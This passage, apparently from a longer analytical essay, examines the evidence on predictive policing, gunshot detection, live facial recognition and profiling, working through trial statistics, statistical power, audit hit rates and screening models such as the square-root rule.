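The 7.4% figure is also open to confounding, because the researchers randomised which map officers received but not how long officers spent in the boxes. On a day with many emergency calls, officers have less free time for the boxes and there is probably more crime, so patrol minutes and crime would move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues suggest that calls for service determined how much time officers had available.

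Randomisation does allow a simpler comparison of total crime on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the algorithm's days and 8.9 on the analysts'. The published totals for Southwest leave out some shifts, so they don't allow a fair comparison. The differences in Foothill and North Hollywood are close to zero, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

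The size of the claimed effect is also hard to explain. If the boxes in all three divisions held 4.7% of crime, as they did in Southwest, they would have contained fewer than three crimes a week per division. Patrols couldn't have prevented 4.3 crimes a week there even by stopping every one, so much of the effect must have occurred outside the boxes. Patrols may deter offenders from a whole neighbourhood, but the measured effect inside the boxes was small. Southwest's algorithm boxes held 4.7% of crime (46 crimes) without patrols and 3.9% (38 crimes) with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

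In Shreveport, property crime over the seven months fell from the year before by about 40 crimes per treated district and by 24 per control district. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the true effect could plausibly have been between about 120 fewer crimes and 90 more per district. RAND concluded there was no statistical evidence of an effect.

RAND found that in the first four months crime fell by 35% in the two districts with dedicated teams, compared with their controls. But the third treated district had the same kind of map and no such drop, so the map alone can't explain it. The teams' methods, the extra hours or chance could each account for the drop. In the years before the trial, crime in the three treated districts combined had also diverged from crime in the control districts by as much several times.

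Marked police cars produced the most encouraging result in Philadelphia. Property crime in and around the boxes was 31% lower in districts with a marked car than in control districts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher. The control districts' areas had 68 property crimes over three months, so if that reduction was real, the cars prevented about 21. Five cars patrolled eight hours a day for 90 days, or 3,600 hours in total, which is about 170 hours per crime prevented. A 40% fall in the following eight hours would improve that return, but it wasn't statistically significant either. Neither telling officers about the boxes nor sending unmarked cars made much difference to property crime.

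In the trial's second phase, which covered violent crime, violence was 56% higher in the districts where officers only heard about the boxes. CrimeSolutions' entry on the Philadelphia trial calls this increase statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report that it wasn't. The control districts' areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months, so a few more or fewer would change the percentage a lot.

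### Why a 60% fall could go undetected

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) calculated the Philadelphia trial's power to detect an effect of marked cars on property crime, counting only crimes inside the boxes.

Each group had five districts for 90 days, or 450 district-days. At least one property crime occurred in the boxes on 3.33% of these days in the control districts and on 1.33% in the marked-car districts. That is 15 days against 6, a fall of 60%. If every district-day were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

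√(0.0333 × 0.9667 / 450 + 0.0133 × 0.9867 / 450) ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point. The gap of two points would be twice its standard error, and a trial like this would detect a real gap of that size about 64% of the time, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. But the days aren't independent, because a district with many burglaries on Monday will probably have many on Tuesday. The lottery assigned whole districts, so the trial was closer to a comparison of five districts with five others. Taylor and Ratcliffe allowed for this and got a power of 14%. Even if marked cars really did prevent 60% of these crimes, about six in seven such trials would fail to show it.

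They then calculated what would have happened under other designs. The paper's title refers to Pope Francis's visit to the city in September 2015, for which the researchers scheduled a break between the two phases.

| Change to the trial | Power |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Twice as many days | 14% |
| 15 marked-car districts and 5 control districts | 24% |
| 23 districts in each group | 32% |
| Patrol areas 10 times as large | 63% |
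| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% |

Doubling the length of the trial hardly raises its statistical power, because it adds days from the same ten districts. Only much larger patrol areas reach 80% power, because crime would occur in them on most days. But the calculation assumes that a patrol would still prevent 60% of the crime in an area 15 times as large, which is implausible with one car. Larger areas would also bring more residents under police attention.

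The 60% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 21 days with a crime. If the true effect was smaller, the trial's power was lower still. Taylor and Ratcliffe call the treatment "demonstrably effective", a stronger claim than their own calculation supports. Their strongest additional evidence is a set of graphs showing that property crime fell below its usual range across the marked-car districts. In the graph they show, the fall began before the patrols did, which they attribute partly to the way they smoothed the data.

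A null result from a trial with low power isn't evidence of success, because such a trial can't distinguish a useful programme from a useless one. CrimeSolutions judges that the Philadelphia experiment "did not have its intended effects on crime", but the evidence is consistent with either a large benefit or none. The Shreveport trial also had low power. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

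### Forecasts about people

RAND also evaluated a Chicago programme that made predictions about people instead of places. In 2013 the Chicago police drew up the Strategic Subjects List, which named the 426 people a model rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence, and gave the names to local commanders. Because the police did not choose people for the list at random, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, compared those on it with similar people who were not.

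People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the list had no detectable effect on homicides across the city. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases. If so, counting arrests would have made the model appear to identify shooters when the list itself had drawn police attention to them.

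The police department replied that the study covered an early version of the model, which it had since replaced with a better one. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge the later model's accuracy, but it doesn't address the researchers' other concern, that it was unclear what officers were supposed to do with the names.

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a model on the police records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago. They predicted who would be shot rather than arrested, because police records of shooting victims depend much less than arrest records on where officers choose to look. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

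That is about 65 people, so a programme that halved their risk would prevent about 32 shootings. The researchers estimated that it would be worth up to $123,500 per person, and proposed social services instead of police attention. The back-test shows that the forecast works, but not that any service would halve the risk. The average resident is also a weak baseline, since outreach workers who know the victims of past shootings could probably identify people at above-average risk too.

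The most favourable evidence from police work comes from Milan, where one of the city's two police forces used software that linked robberies by the same offenders and predicted where they would strike next. The forces took turns covering different parts of the city, so which force handled a robbery was close to random. Mastrobuoni (2020), in *Crime Is Terribly Revealing*, found that the force with the software solved a larger share of its robberies.

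Solving robberies is a different outcome from preventing them, although a robber in prison can't rob another shop. The software's task was also easier than that of the programs in the American trials, because it tracked a small number of repeat robbers who tended to stick to their habits. Police could act on its forecasts by waiting for a particular robber, whereas a patrol in Philadelphia had to deter anyone who might break into a house or car on a given block.

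## Audits of policing tools in daily use

Most police forces buy software without running a trial. Outsiders can check it by matching its output with later records, such as crime reports and arrests. Such an audit covers months of ordinary use rather than a few selected successes. But it has no control group unless the auditor can find one, and the records usually lack the data to fill at least one cell of the four-cell table.

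### Geolitica in Plainfield

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published in 2023 by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, examines 23,631 predictions by Geolitica, a company called PredPol until 2021. The predictions covered Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, from late February to mid-December 2018. Each gave a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a police shift of 11 and a quarter hours. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that box during that shift. Fewer than 100 were correct, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

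The reporters kept only the boxes that police had not visited, so that patrols couldn't have prevented the predicted crimes. This required records of where officers had been, and of the 38 police departments for which the reporters had Geolitica's predictions, only Plainfield supplied enough. Its officers had visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidences because the department had never used the software to direct patrols. Like the researchers in Los Angeles and Kent, the city had therefore collected forecasts that nobody acted on, though it had not meant to.

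Adding the visited boxes back made no real difference. Nobody reported a matching crime in any of the 81 visited boxes for robbery, assault or burglary. A vendor could not fairly present this as deterrence, because at the hit rates in the unvisited boxes, 81 boxes would have produced only about 0.3 crimes.

### What random boxes would have scored

The hit rate was bound to be low because the software issued far more predictions than there were crimes. It made 80 predictions a day, while residents and police together reported 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days. Even if the 5,722 boxes for robberies and assaults had caught all 139 of those crimes, the hit rate would have been about 2.4%, counting each crime once. The actual rate of 0.6% is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

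The Markup published enough detail about its method to estimate one. Plainfield covers about six square miles. The reporters enlarged the boxes to 600 feet square, to allow for imprecise addresses, so each box covered about 1/465 of the city. The chance that a randomly placed prediction would match a crime is

crimes per day × share of the day in a shift × share of the city in a box

For robberies and assaults, that is (139 / 297) × (11.25 / 24) × (1 / 465), or about 0.05%.

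| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes that a prediction matched | 20 | 8 |
| Matches expected from random boxes | about 3 | about 4 |
| Lift | about 7 | about 2 |

The Markup's conclusion that Geolitica did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is fair for burglary, where random boxes would match eight or more crimes about one time in 20. It is too harsh for robbery and assault, where Geolitica's boxes matched about seven times as many crimes as random boxes would have. In the Los Angeles trial, the company's boxes held nearly five times as much crime as random ones, so the Plainfield result doesn't contradict the earlier research.

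A lift of 7 is still easy to get because crime clusters heavily. In Seattle, half of all reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the blocks, so someone who knew those blocks could have achieved a lift of about 11 by choosing them. A useful test would have compared Geolitica's boxes with the places Plainfield's officers would have chosen, or with a map of the previous year's crimes, but the audit made neither comparison. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another Geolitica customer, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

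The software would also have been a poor guide for patrols. Recorded visits to boxes in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes. If officers had spent that long in every box predicted for robbery or assault, they would have patrolled for about 1,900 hours and been present for about one crime. The patrols might also have deterred some crimes after officers left.

Plainfield is unusual among these audits because all four cells can be filled, though only for reported crime. Federal surveys suggest that only about 41% of violent crimes are reported to the police. If the same was true in Plainfield, the real hit rate for robbery and assault was nearer 1.4%, but the hit rate for random boxes would have risen in the same proportion. The lift would change only if victims in the predicted boxes reported crimes at a different rate from victims elsewhere.

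Geolitica did not answer the reporters' questions, though it has warned Elgin's police that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". Plainfield had already dropped the software after paying $20,500 for the first year and agreeing to pay $15,500 for another. Captain David Guarino said the department rarely used it, if at all. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction.

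A former Plainfield sergeant was more enthusiastic on Geolitica's website, where he described a robbery at a restaurant ten feet from a prediction and said he loved the department's successes. Guarino didn't know of the incident, but it may well have happened, since the predictions matched 20 robberies and assaults in ten months. Random boxes would have matched about seven, so the department could have had several such stories even if the predictions were no better than chance.

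Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol platform. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. In 2018, it had bought HunchLab, the program in the Philadelphia trial.

### The inspector general's review in Los Angeles

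In March 2019, the inspector general of the Los Angeles police, who reports to a civilian board, reviewed two of the department's programmes, PredPol and Operation LASER. The department's officers had taken part in PredPol's best-known trial. LASER marked out areas with a lot of gun crime and drew up lists of "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. Officers gave people points, for example five for gang membership and one for each recent contact with police. A stop could therefore raise a person's score, which could lead to more stops.

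The inspector general found that 44% of the people on the lists had been arrested for a violent crime once or never, and that about half had never been arrested for a gun crime. The lists therefore included many people who didn't fit their stated purpose. The review doesn't show whether the scores predicted violence, because it compared the lists with past arrests and not with what people did later. It doesn't report hits, false positives, or the violent offenders whom the lists left out. Unlike RAND's study of Chicago's list, it also had no comparison group of similar people who were not on the lists.

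The inspector general couldn't reach a verdict on PredPol. Although the department had used the software for years, its records of officers' visits to the boxes were too inconsistent to show whether the patrols had reduced crime.

The police suspended the offender lists in August 2018. The chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. He dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on the budget rather than the software's accuracy.

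### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts to detect gunfire. Software classifies loud noises and estimates where they came from. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording, and police receive an alert if the reviewer thinks it was gunfire. In screening terms, the alert flags a place and the patrol car's visit is the inspection.

Chicago's inspector general audited these visits in 2021. Between January 2020 and May 2021, police answered 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Officers recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those the rate is 10.9%. The inspector general tied at least 1,056 street stops to particular alerts. Some officers had also started to treat an area's history of alerts as a reason to stop people there.

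New York's comptroller, the city's elected auditor, got similar results in a 2024 audit. In the sampled months of 2022 and 2023, officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts.

Some of the other 80% to 92% of alerts were real gunfire. A revolver doesn't eject its cartridge cases, and people can pick up the cases from other guns before the police arrive, so a real shot may leave nothing to find. Officers who doubt an alert may also search half-heartedly, like the inspectors who hurried through the random customs checks. The false positive cell mixes fireworks with real gunfire, and neither audit could separate them. The company can argue that most of these alerts were real, and its critics that most were not, without contradicting the records.

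The other gap is gunfire that the microphones missed. Police can identify some of it from emergency calls and from victims who turn up at hospitals, but not shots that hit nobody and go unreported. Although New York's contract did measure missed shootings, its performance standard ignored unconfirmed alerts. This gave the company a reason to report any doubtful noise, since an extra alert could prevent a miss and would never count against it.

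Emergency calls are the natural comparison group for alerts from ShotSpotter's microphones. If officers found evidence after 10% of alerts and 10% of calls reporting gunfire, the two would be about equally reliable, and the important number would be the shootings that nobody phoned in. For example, if ShotSpotter sent 1,000 alerts, officers confirmed 100 shootings and residents had reported 80 of them, there would be 20 incremental hits.

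Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, let the city's ShotSpotter contract lapse, and the city switched off the system in September 2024. New York's comptroller advised the police to evaluate ShotSpotter properly before paying for more of it, and the police renewed their contract a few months later.

### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police publish better data than any of these agencies. Their cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and give each comparison a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, a nearby officer gets an alert and decides whether to approach the person. The watchlist includes people wanted by the police or the courts, and people who must obey certain conditions, such as registered sex offenders.

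The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every use of the force's live facial recognition cameras from 6 January to 16 October 2026. It gives no totals, so the figures here are sums of its rows, and they are approximate because a few rows don't add up. In 295 deployments the cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced 2,878 alerts, 17 of which the force classed as false. Officers made 1,496 arrests, took some other action in 312 cases and took no action in 1,051.

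| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | at most 2,861 | at least 17 | 2,878 |
| No alert | unknown | unknown | about 4.64 million |

Nobody can calculate the recall because the number of listed people who walked past without an alert is unknown. They may have worn a hood, looked down or scored just under the threshold, which was 0.64 at every deployment. If there were 3,000 of them, the cameras found about half of the listed people who passed. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* describes a 2023 laboratory test in which the force's software wrongly matched about one person in 6,000 against 10,000 images. The rate on the street in 2026 was one in 273,000, against watchlists of about 18,000. A stricter threshold than the one in the test would explain the lower rate, but it would also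 let more wanted people through.

### What counts as a false alert

The Metropolitan Police reports false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a rate of 0.0003%, based on 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Any system that flags very few people will score well on this measure. A system that flagged 2,878 of 4.65 million people at random, all of them wrongly, would have a false alert rate of only 0.06%.

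The alternative is to divide false alerts by all alerts. According to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, false alerts made up 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. In 2026 the share was about 0.6%. The system now does far better on this less favorable measure, so the argument over denominators matters much less than it did.

How the force defines a true alert matters more. The 2026 record includes 49 "true alerts unconfirmed", which means the force believed the match but did not confirm who the person was. In the worst case, if all 49 were mistakes, there were 66 false alerts, which is still a low rate at 2.3% of the total.

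The 1,051 alerts that led to no action are a bigger problem. Nearly all of them count as true alerts because the cameras recognised the right person. In customs screening, a container flagged by the software would count as a false positive if an officer opened it and found nothing wrong. By that standard, 37% of the London alerts were false positives. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) makes the same point about 2025, when 925 people faced no further action and 1,130 were arrested. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the cameras.

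The force can reasonably defend some of these cases, since it may want to check that sex offenders are obeying court orders. In July 2025 one such check found a man using a browsing app that his order banned, and he went to prison. But the published record doesn't separate useful checks from out-of-date watchlist entries, and it doesn't show how many of the 1,051 people were stopped by officers. The mayor told Garbett that police need not make a record when they stop and speak to someone, so, as with the Border Patrol, stops of innocent people can go unrecorded.

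Eight of the 10 people in the false alerts for 2024–25 were black. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force's reply that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalances were not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if mistakes fell equally on everyone, chance would produce a result this lopsided less than 5% of the time unless about half the people walking past the cameras were black. About 14% of Londoners are black. The share is probably higher where the cameras go, since Garbett found that the force deployed them more often in areas with fewer white residents than average, but half seems high. One possible cause is that the watchlist contains a lot of black faces, which would give black passers-by more people to be mistaken for even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The force could settle much of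 this by estimating the ethnic mix of the crowds and publishing the ethnicity of everyone in the 2026 false alerts.

The force said that officers didn't stop four of the 10 people who were falsely flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But in February 2024, before that period began, a false alert led officers to stop Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station on his way home from volunteering with a group that tries to prevent knife crime. According to Garbett, they held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport. He took the force to the High Court and lost. The ruling was about whether the force's policy was lawful. Like the verdict in Schott's case in Texas, it did not measure the system's accuracy, though the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* welcomes it as proof that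 the technology works.

### Arrests compared with what?

About half of the alerts led to an arrest, several times the rate for ordinary stop and search. That comparison favours the cameras because they are used to find people who are already wanted. Of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself. The counterfactual is what officers might otherwise have done to find them, such as knocking on doors or waiting for them to be stopped for something else.

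No comparison group exists for the cameras. Garbett reports that the force never wrote a business case for them, doesn't collate their costs and won't say how many officers attend. The 2026 deployments lasted about five hours on average and produced roughly one arrest an hour, so each arrest took about 10 hours of police time if 10 officers attended, or about 30 hours if 30 did. The force says the cameras allow more arrests than the same officers could make without them. It may be right, but it hasn't published the figures that would show this.

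Some individual cases are better evidence than the totals. One man arrested at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 had been wanted since 2015. The police had failed to find him for nearly 10 years, so he probably would not have been arrested without the cameras. The cameras make less difference when someone has been wanted for a week and their address is on file. The force could publish how long each person had been wanted, which would give a rough idea of how many arrests the cameras added.

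Another force's trial shows how much the results depend on the watchlist and the location. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The technology produced one false match and led to no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests.

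The Metropolitan Police's strongest claim about crime comes from Croydon, in south London, where the force mounted facial recognition cameras on street furniture instead of using a van. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reports that the pilot led to 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the force said it had cut crime by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* adds that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert.

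An arrest every 35 minutes means the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or 2% of the time. They could still have reduced crime, because more than 60% of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon and some would have offended again. But the published results are a before-and-after comparison, with no similar town centre as a control. The force also picked the area partly because crime there was high, and it had used facial recognition vans there before the pilot.

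The Metropolitan Police decided to keep the Croydon cameras. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported plans for the West End and Soho. Critics said the force was "rushing ahead" without regulation. The government has promised 40 more facial-recognition vans for town centres in England and Wales, and a new legal framework. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) listed reports that permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December.

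## Deterrence and adaptation, which hit rates do not measure

If a screen deters people from breaking the law, officers will find few violations, so an agency with a low hit rate can argue that its screen is working. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) quotes Donald Carty, a former chief executive of American Airlines, who called computerised passenger profiling "the right answer to security" and suggested that it would stop terrorists from attempting an attack.

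The deterrence argument is sound in principle, since a tax office should prefer honest returns to successful audits. But hit records can't refute it, because an agency can present rising hits as proof that the screen catches people and falling hits as proof that it deters them.

Deterrence also depends more on recall than on the hit rate, because a smuggler cares about the chance that officers will open his own shipment, not about how many honest importers they delay. In the customs example that chance was 20% under the model and 5% under a lottery. The behaviour detection officers at American airports probably had a recall of 0.5% at best, so an attacker who knew the odds had little to fear from them. A screen can deter only people who know about it, so the Border Patrol's secrecy about its plate-reader programme weakens any claim that the programme deterred smugglers.

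### Three reasons for hits to fall

Suppose the customs office in the example keeps inspecting 50,000 declarations a year, and its hits fall from 2,000 to 1,000. Fewer importers may be cheating, cheaters may have learned to make their declarations look ordinary, or the model may have become less accurate as trade changed.

| | Before | Fewer people cheat | Cheats adapt | Model goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
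| Violations | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hits | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Missed violations | 8,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Hits expected in 10,000 random inspections | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The office's ordinary records look the same in all three cases. Random inspections would show whether fewer people were cheating, because the gap between 50 hits and 100 is too large to be chance. But they would mislead the office if smugglers had started hiding goods better, because officers would find less in both random and targeted inspections. The office would need an outside check, such as a comparison with trading partners' export records, like the one researchers made in Togo.

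Adaptation and staleness are harder to separate. If the office used the model at some ports and its old rules at others, changes in world trade would affect both groups of ports, while cheats' reactions to the model should appear mainly where the office used it. The difference matters because retraining can repair a stale model, but cheats who adapted once may adapt again.

### Threatening inspection at random

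The best measurement of deterrence comes from Danish income tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited, whatever their returns looked like. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was 50%.

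Past audits and threatening letters both raised self-reported income, but neither affected income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority. The first year's audits had found substantial evasion on self-reported income and almost none on income reported by third parties.

This design avoids the selective labels problem because everyone files a return, so the researchers could compare what the groups declared without auditing anybody again. The threat of an audit made no difference to declared wages, presumably because people knew the authority already had the figures from third parties. A model that checked only wages would find almost nothing, and the agency might wrongly credit its audits with keeping people honest.

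The experiment shows that audits deter, but not that a particular model does, because it compared audits with no audits, not one way of choosing whom to audit with another. The letters also raised the chance of an audit to 50% or 100%, whereas a new model may change a taxpayer's odds by an amount nobody notices.

The Madagascar customs trial sent its random warnings to inspectors, not importers, so it didn't measure whether importers became more honest. A customs service could copy the Danish design by telling randomly chosen importers to expect more inspections, then comparing their declared prices per kilogram with everyone else's. The patrol trials are the closest policing equivalents, but they were too small to settle the question.

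Even a real fall in one kind of crime may only mean that offenders have switched to another. *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Bernard Harcourt, 2006) cites research on the metal detectors that airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell dramatically, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. Stronger protection at American embassies reduced attacks on them for a while, but assassinations increased. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed, but they show why an agency that claims to have deterred one crime should also count the likely substitutes.

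### Fixed profiles and random selection

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, studied the computer system that chose American air passengers for extra screening. They found that if a terrorist group knows which of its members the system rates as low-risk, profiling protects an airport no better than random selection alone.

Martonosi and Barnett put the argument into a formula. Let p₁ be the chance that the basic screening everyone gets will stop an attacker, and p₂ the chance that extra screening will. C is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, and r is the share of unflagged passengers whom the airport picks at random for extra screening. Then

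chance of stopping the attacker = p₁ + [C + (1 − C) × r] × (p₂ − p₁)

If the group knows that its chosen member has a low rating, C is zero, and only r is left in the brackets.

Suppose that p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85% and C is 60%, which are Martonosi and Barnett's illustrative values, and that the airport can give extra screening to 8% of passengers. It can choose all of them at random, or choose 6% of passengers by profile and 2% at random.

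| Chance of stopping the attacker | All 8% random | 6% profile, 2% random |
|---|---|---|
| Group doesn't know its members' ratings | 25% | 60% |
| Group knows its members' ratings | 25% | 21% |

With these numbers, random selection is better only if the group has more than about a 90% chance of knowing the ratings. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the profile flags 60% of attackers, which nobody has demonstrated.

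Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that the group has an unlimited supply of members, that the system rates each member independently, and that the ratings stay the same. They also implicitly assumed that the group will attack regardless of what it learns. Martonosi and Barnett dispute the last assumption with the example of a lone attacker who gives up if his chance of success is below 25%. If he doesn't know his rating, his chance is 41%, so he attacks. If he does know it, there is a 60% chance that it is high, in which case his chance of success is 15% and he doesn't attack. There is a 40% chance that it is low, in which case he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The probability of a successful attack is therefore 32% if he knows his rating, so the airport is safer than if he doesn't.

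The formula also shows that a profile is worthless if extra screening detects no more than basic screening does. In undercover tests at 15 American airports in 2003, testers repeatedly got weapons and explosives past screeners, so an 85% detection rate may be optimistic. For the values above, improving basic screening by one point while holding the gap between the two levels constant raises the chance of stopping an attacker by one point, whereas improving the profile by one point raises it by only 0.65 points.

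### The square-root rule

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, William Press (2009) modeled a search for one wrongdoer in a population where the government knows exactly how likely each person is to be the wrongdoer. Officers screen one person at a time and keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may screen the same innocent person repeatedly. Press asked how often they should pick each person to find the wrongdoer with the fewest screenings.

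Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the wrongdoer, and qᵢ the probability that any one screening picks person i. If person i is the wrongdoer, officers will need 1/qᵢ screenings on average, so the expected number is

μ = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

Shifting a small amount of screening, δ, from person j to person i raises μ by about δ × pⱼ/qⱼ² and lowers it by about δ × pᵢ/qᵢ². When no such shift can lower μ overall, pᵢ/qᵢ² must be the same for everyone, so each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

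*Researcher proposes statistical method to enhance airport secondary security screenings* (2009), a press release from Press's university, gives the example of a person who is 16 times as risky as others and, under the rule, is screened four times as often. Suppose one of 17 people has a 1 in 2 chance of being the wrongdoer and each of the other 16 has a 1 in 32 chance.

| How officers choose | Share of screenings spent on the riskiest person | Average screenings if that person is guilty | Average if someone else is guilty | Overall average |
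|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 5.9% | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 2 | 32 | 17 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 20% | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Each person once, riskiest first | | 1 | 9.5 | 5.25 |

Screening in proportion to risk is no better than ignoring risk, because half of the screenings go to one person whom officers may already have cleared many times. Proportional screening has no advantage for any set of risks, since μ equals the number of people whenever qᵢ = pᵢ.

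The last row shows how much depends on the officers' lack of records. In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) also assume that the population contains exactly one wrongdoer, that the risks are correct and never change, and that everyone has some chance of selection. If officers might overlook the wrongdoer, qᵢ should instead be proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance that officers who screen person i recognise them if they are the wrongdoer.

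In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, Xiao-Li Meng (2012) objected that Press had chosen the wrong goal for an airport. A bomber has to get through only once, so officers should minimise the chance that he escapes, not the average time it takes to find him. In Meng's example, officers can screen 220 of 880 passengers. The bomber escapes 75% of the time if they choose at random, 33.75% under a corrected square-root rule, and 15% if they screen the 220 riskiest. Meng also showed that if officers get many separate chances to catch the same person, the rule that minimises escape moves towards screening everyone equally.

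Meng's criterion suits screening for bombs, while Press's result is more relevant to smugglers who send a shipment every week. Customs offices keep records, so they don't need to follow the square-root rule, but they can still waste inspections in the way Press described. The DATE model did this in country T when it kept picking the same importers.

### When profiling raises crime

Press and Meng treat each person's risk as fixed. Harcourt, in *Rethinking Racial Profiling* (2004) and his book *Against Prediction*, considers what happens when people respond to the searches. If police search one group more with the same staff, they must search everyone else less. Offending then falls in the first group and rises among everyone else. Total crime goes up if the profiled group responds less to policing than everyone else does.

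Suppose 100,000 drivers use a road, and 20,000 of them belong to a group the police are considering profiling. The police can search 10,000 drivers and always find any contraband those drivers carry. When they search 10% of this group and 10% of other drivers, 8% of the group and 4% of the others carry contraband. The police then switch to searching 30% of the group and 5% of the others.

In the less responsive case below, each extra percentage point of searching lowers offending by 0.1 points in the profiled group and 0.2 points among the others. In the more responsive case, it lowers offending by 0.2 points in the profiled group and 0.1 points among the others.

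| | Equal searching | Profiling a less responsive group | Profiling a more responsive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders in the profiled group | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Other offenders | 3,200 | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| All offenders | 4,800 | 5,200 | 4,400 |
| Hits | 480 | 560 | 420 |
| Hit rate | 4.8% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

In this example the hit rate moves in the wrong direction both times, rising when profiling adds 400 offenders and falling when profiling removes 400.

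*Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005) applies this to a common test of police bias. The test assumes that officers only want hits, in which case unbiased officers should have equal hit rates across groups. In Missouri in 2001, police found contraband on 22% of the white drivers they searched, 15% of the black drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers, which looks like bias under that test. But officers who want to minimise crime should search each group until one more search would deter the same number of offences in either, and their hit rates needn't be equal. In the last column above, police search the profiled group six times as often and have a lower hit rate there, 4% against 4.5%, yet crime falls. Dominitz and Knowles conclude that police could defend such a pattern by showing that the group they search more is also more responsive to searches.

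Harcourt's critics mostly accept his arithmetic. Margalioth, in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, replies that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. An earlier article, *Targeting the Majority* (2006), explains that police should concentrate on marginal offenders, the people whom a search would deter, and that these people may not belong to the group with the higher crime rate. This reply defends profiling in theory, but not the usual screening model, which predicts who is breaking the law rather than who would be deterred.

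Peter Moskos, who reviewed the book, finds the argument more convincing in theory than in practice, because it relies on offenders weighing risks as economists assume they do. If neither group responds to searches, profiling can't raise crime or deter it.

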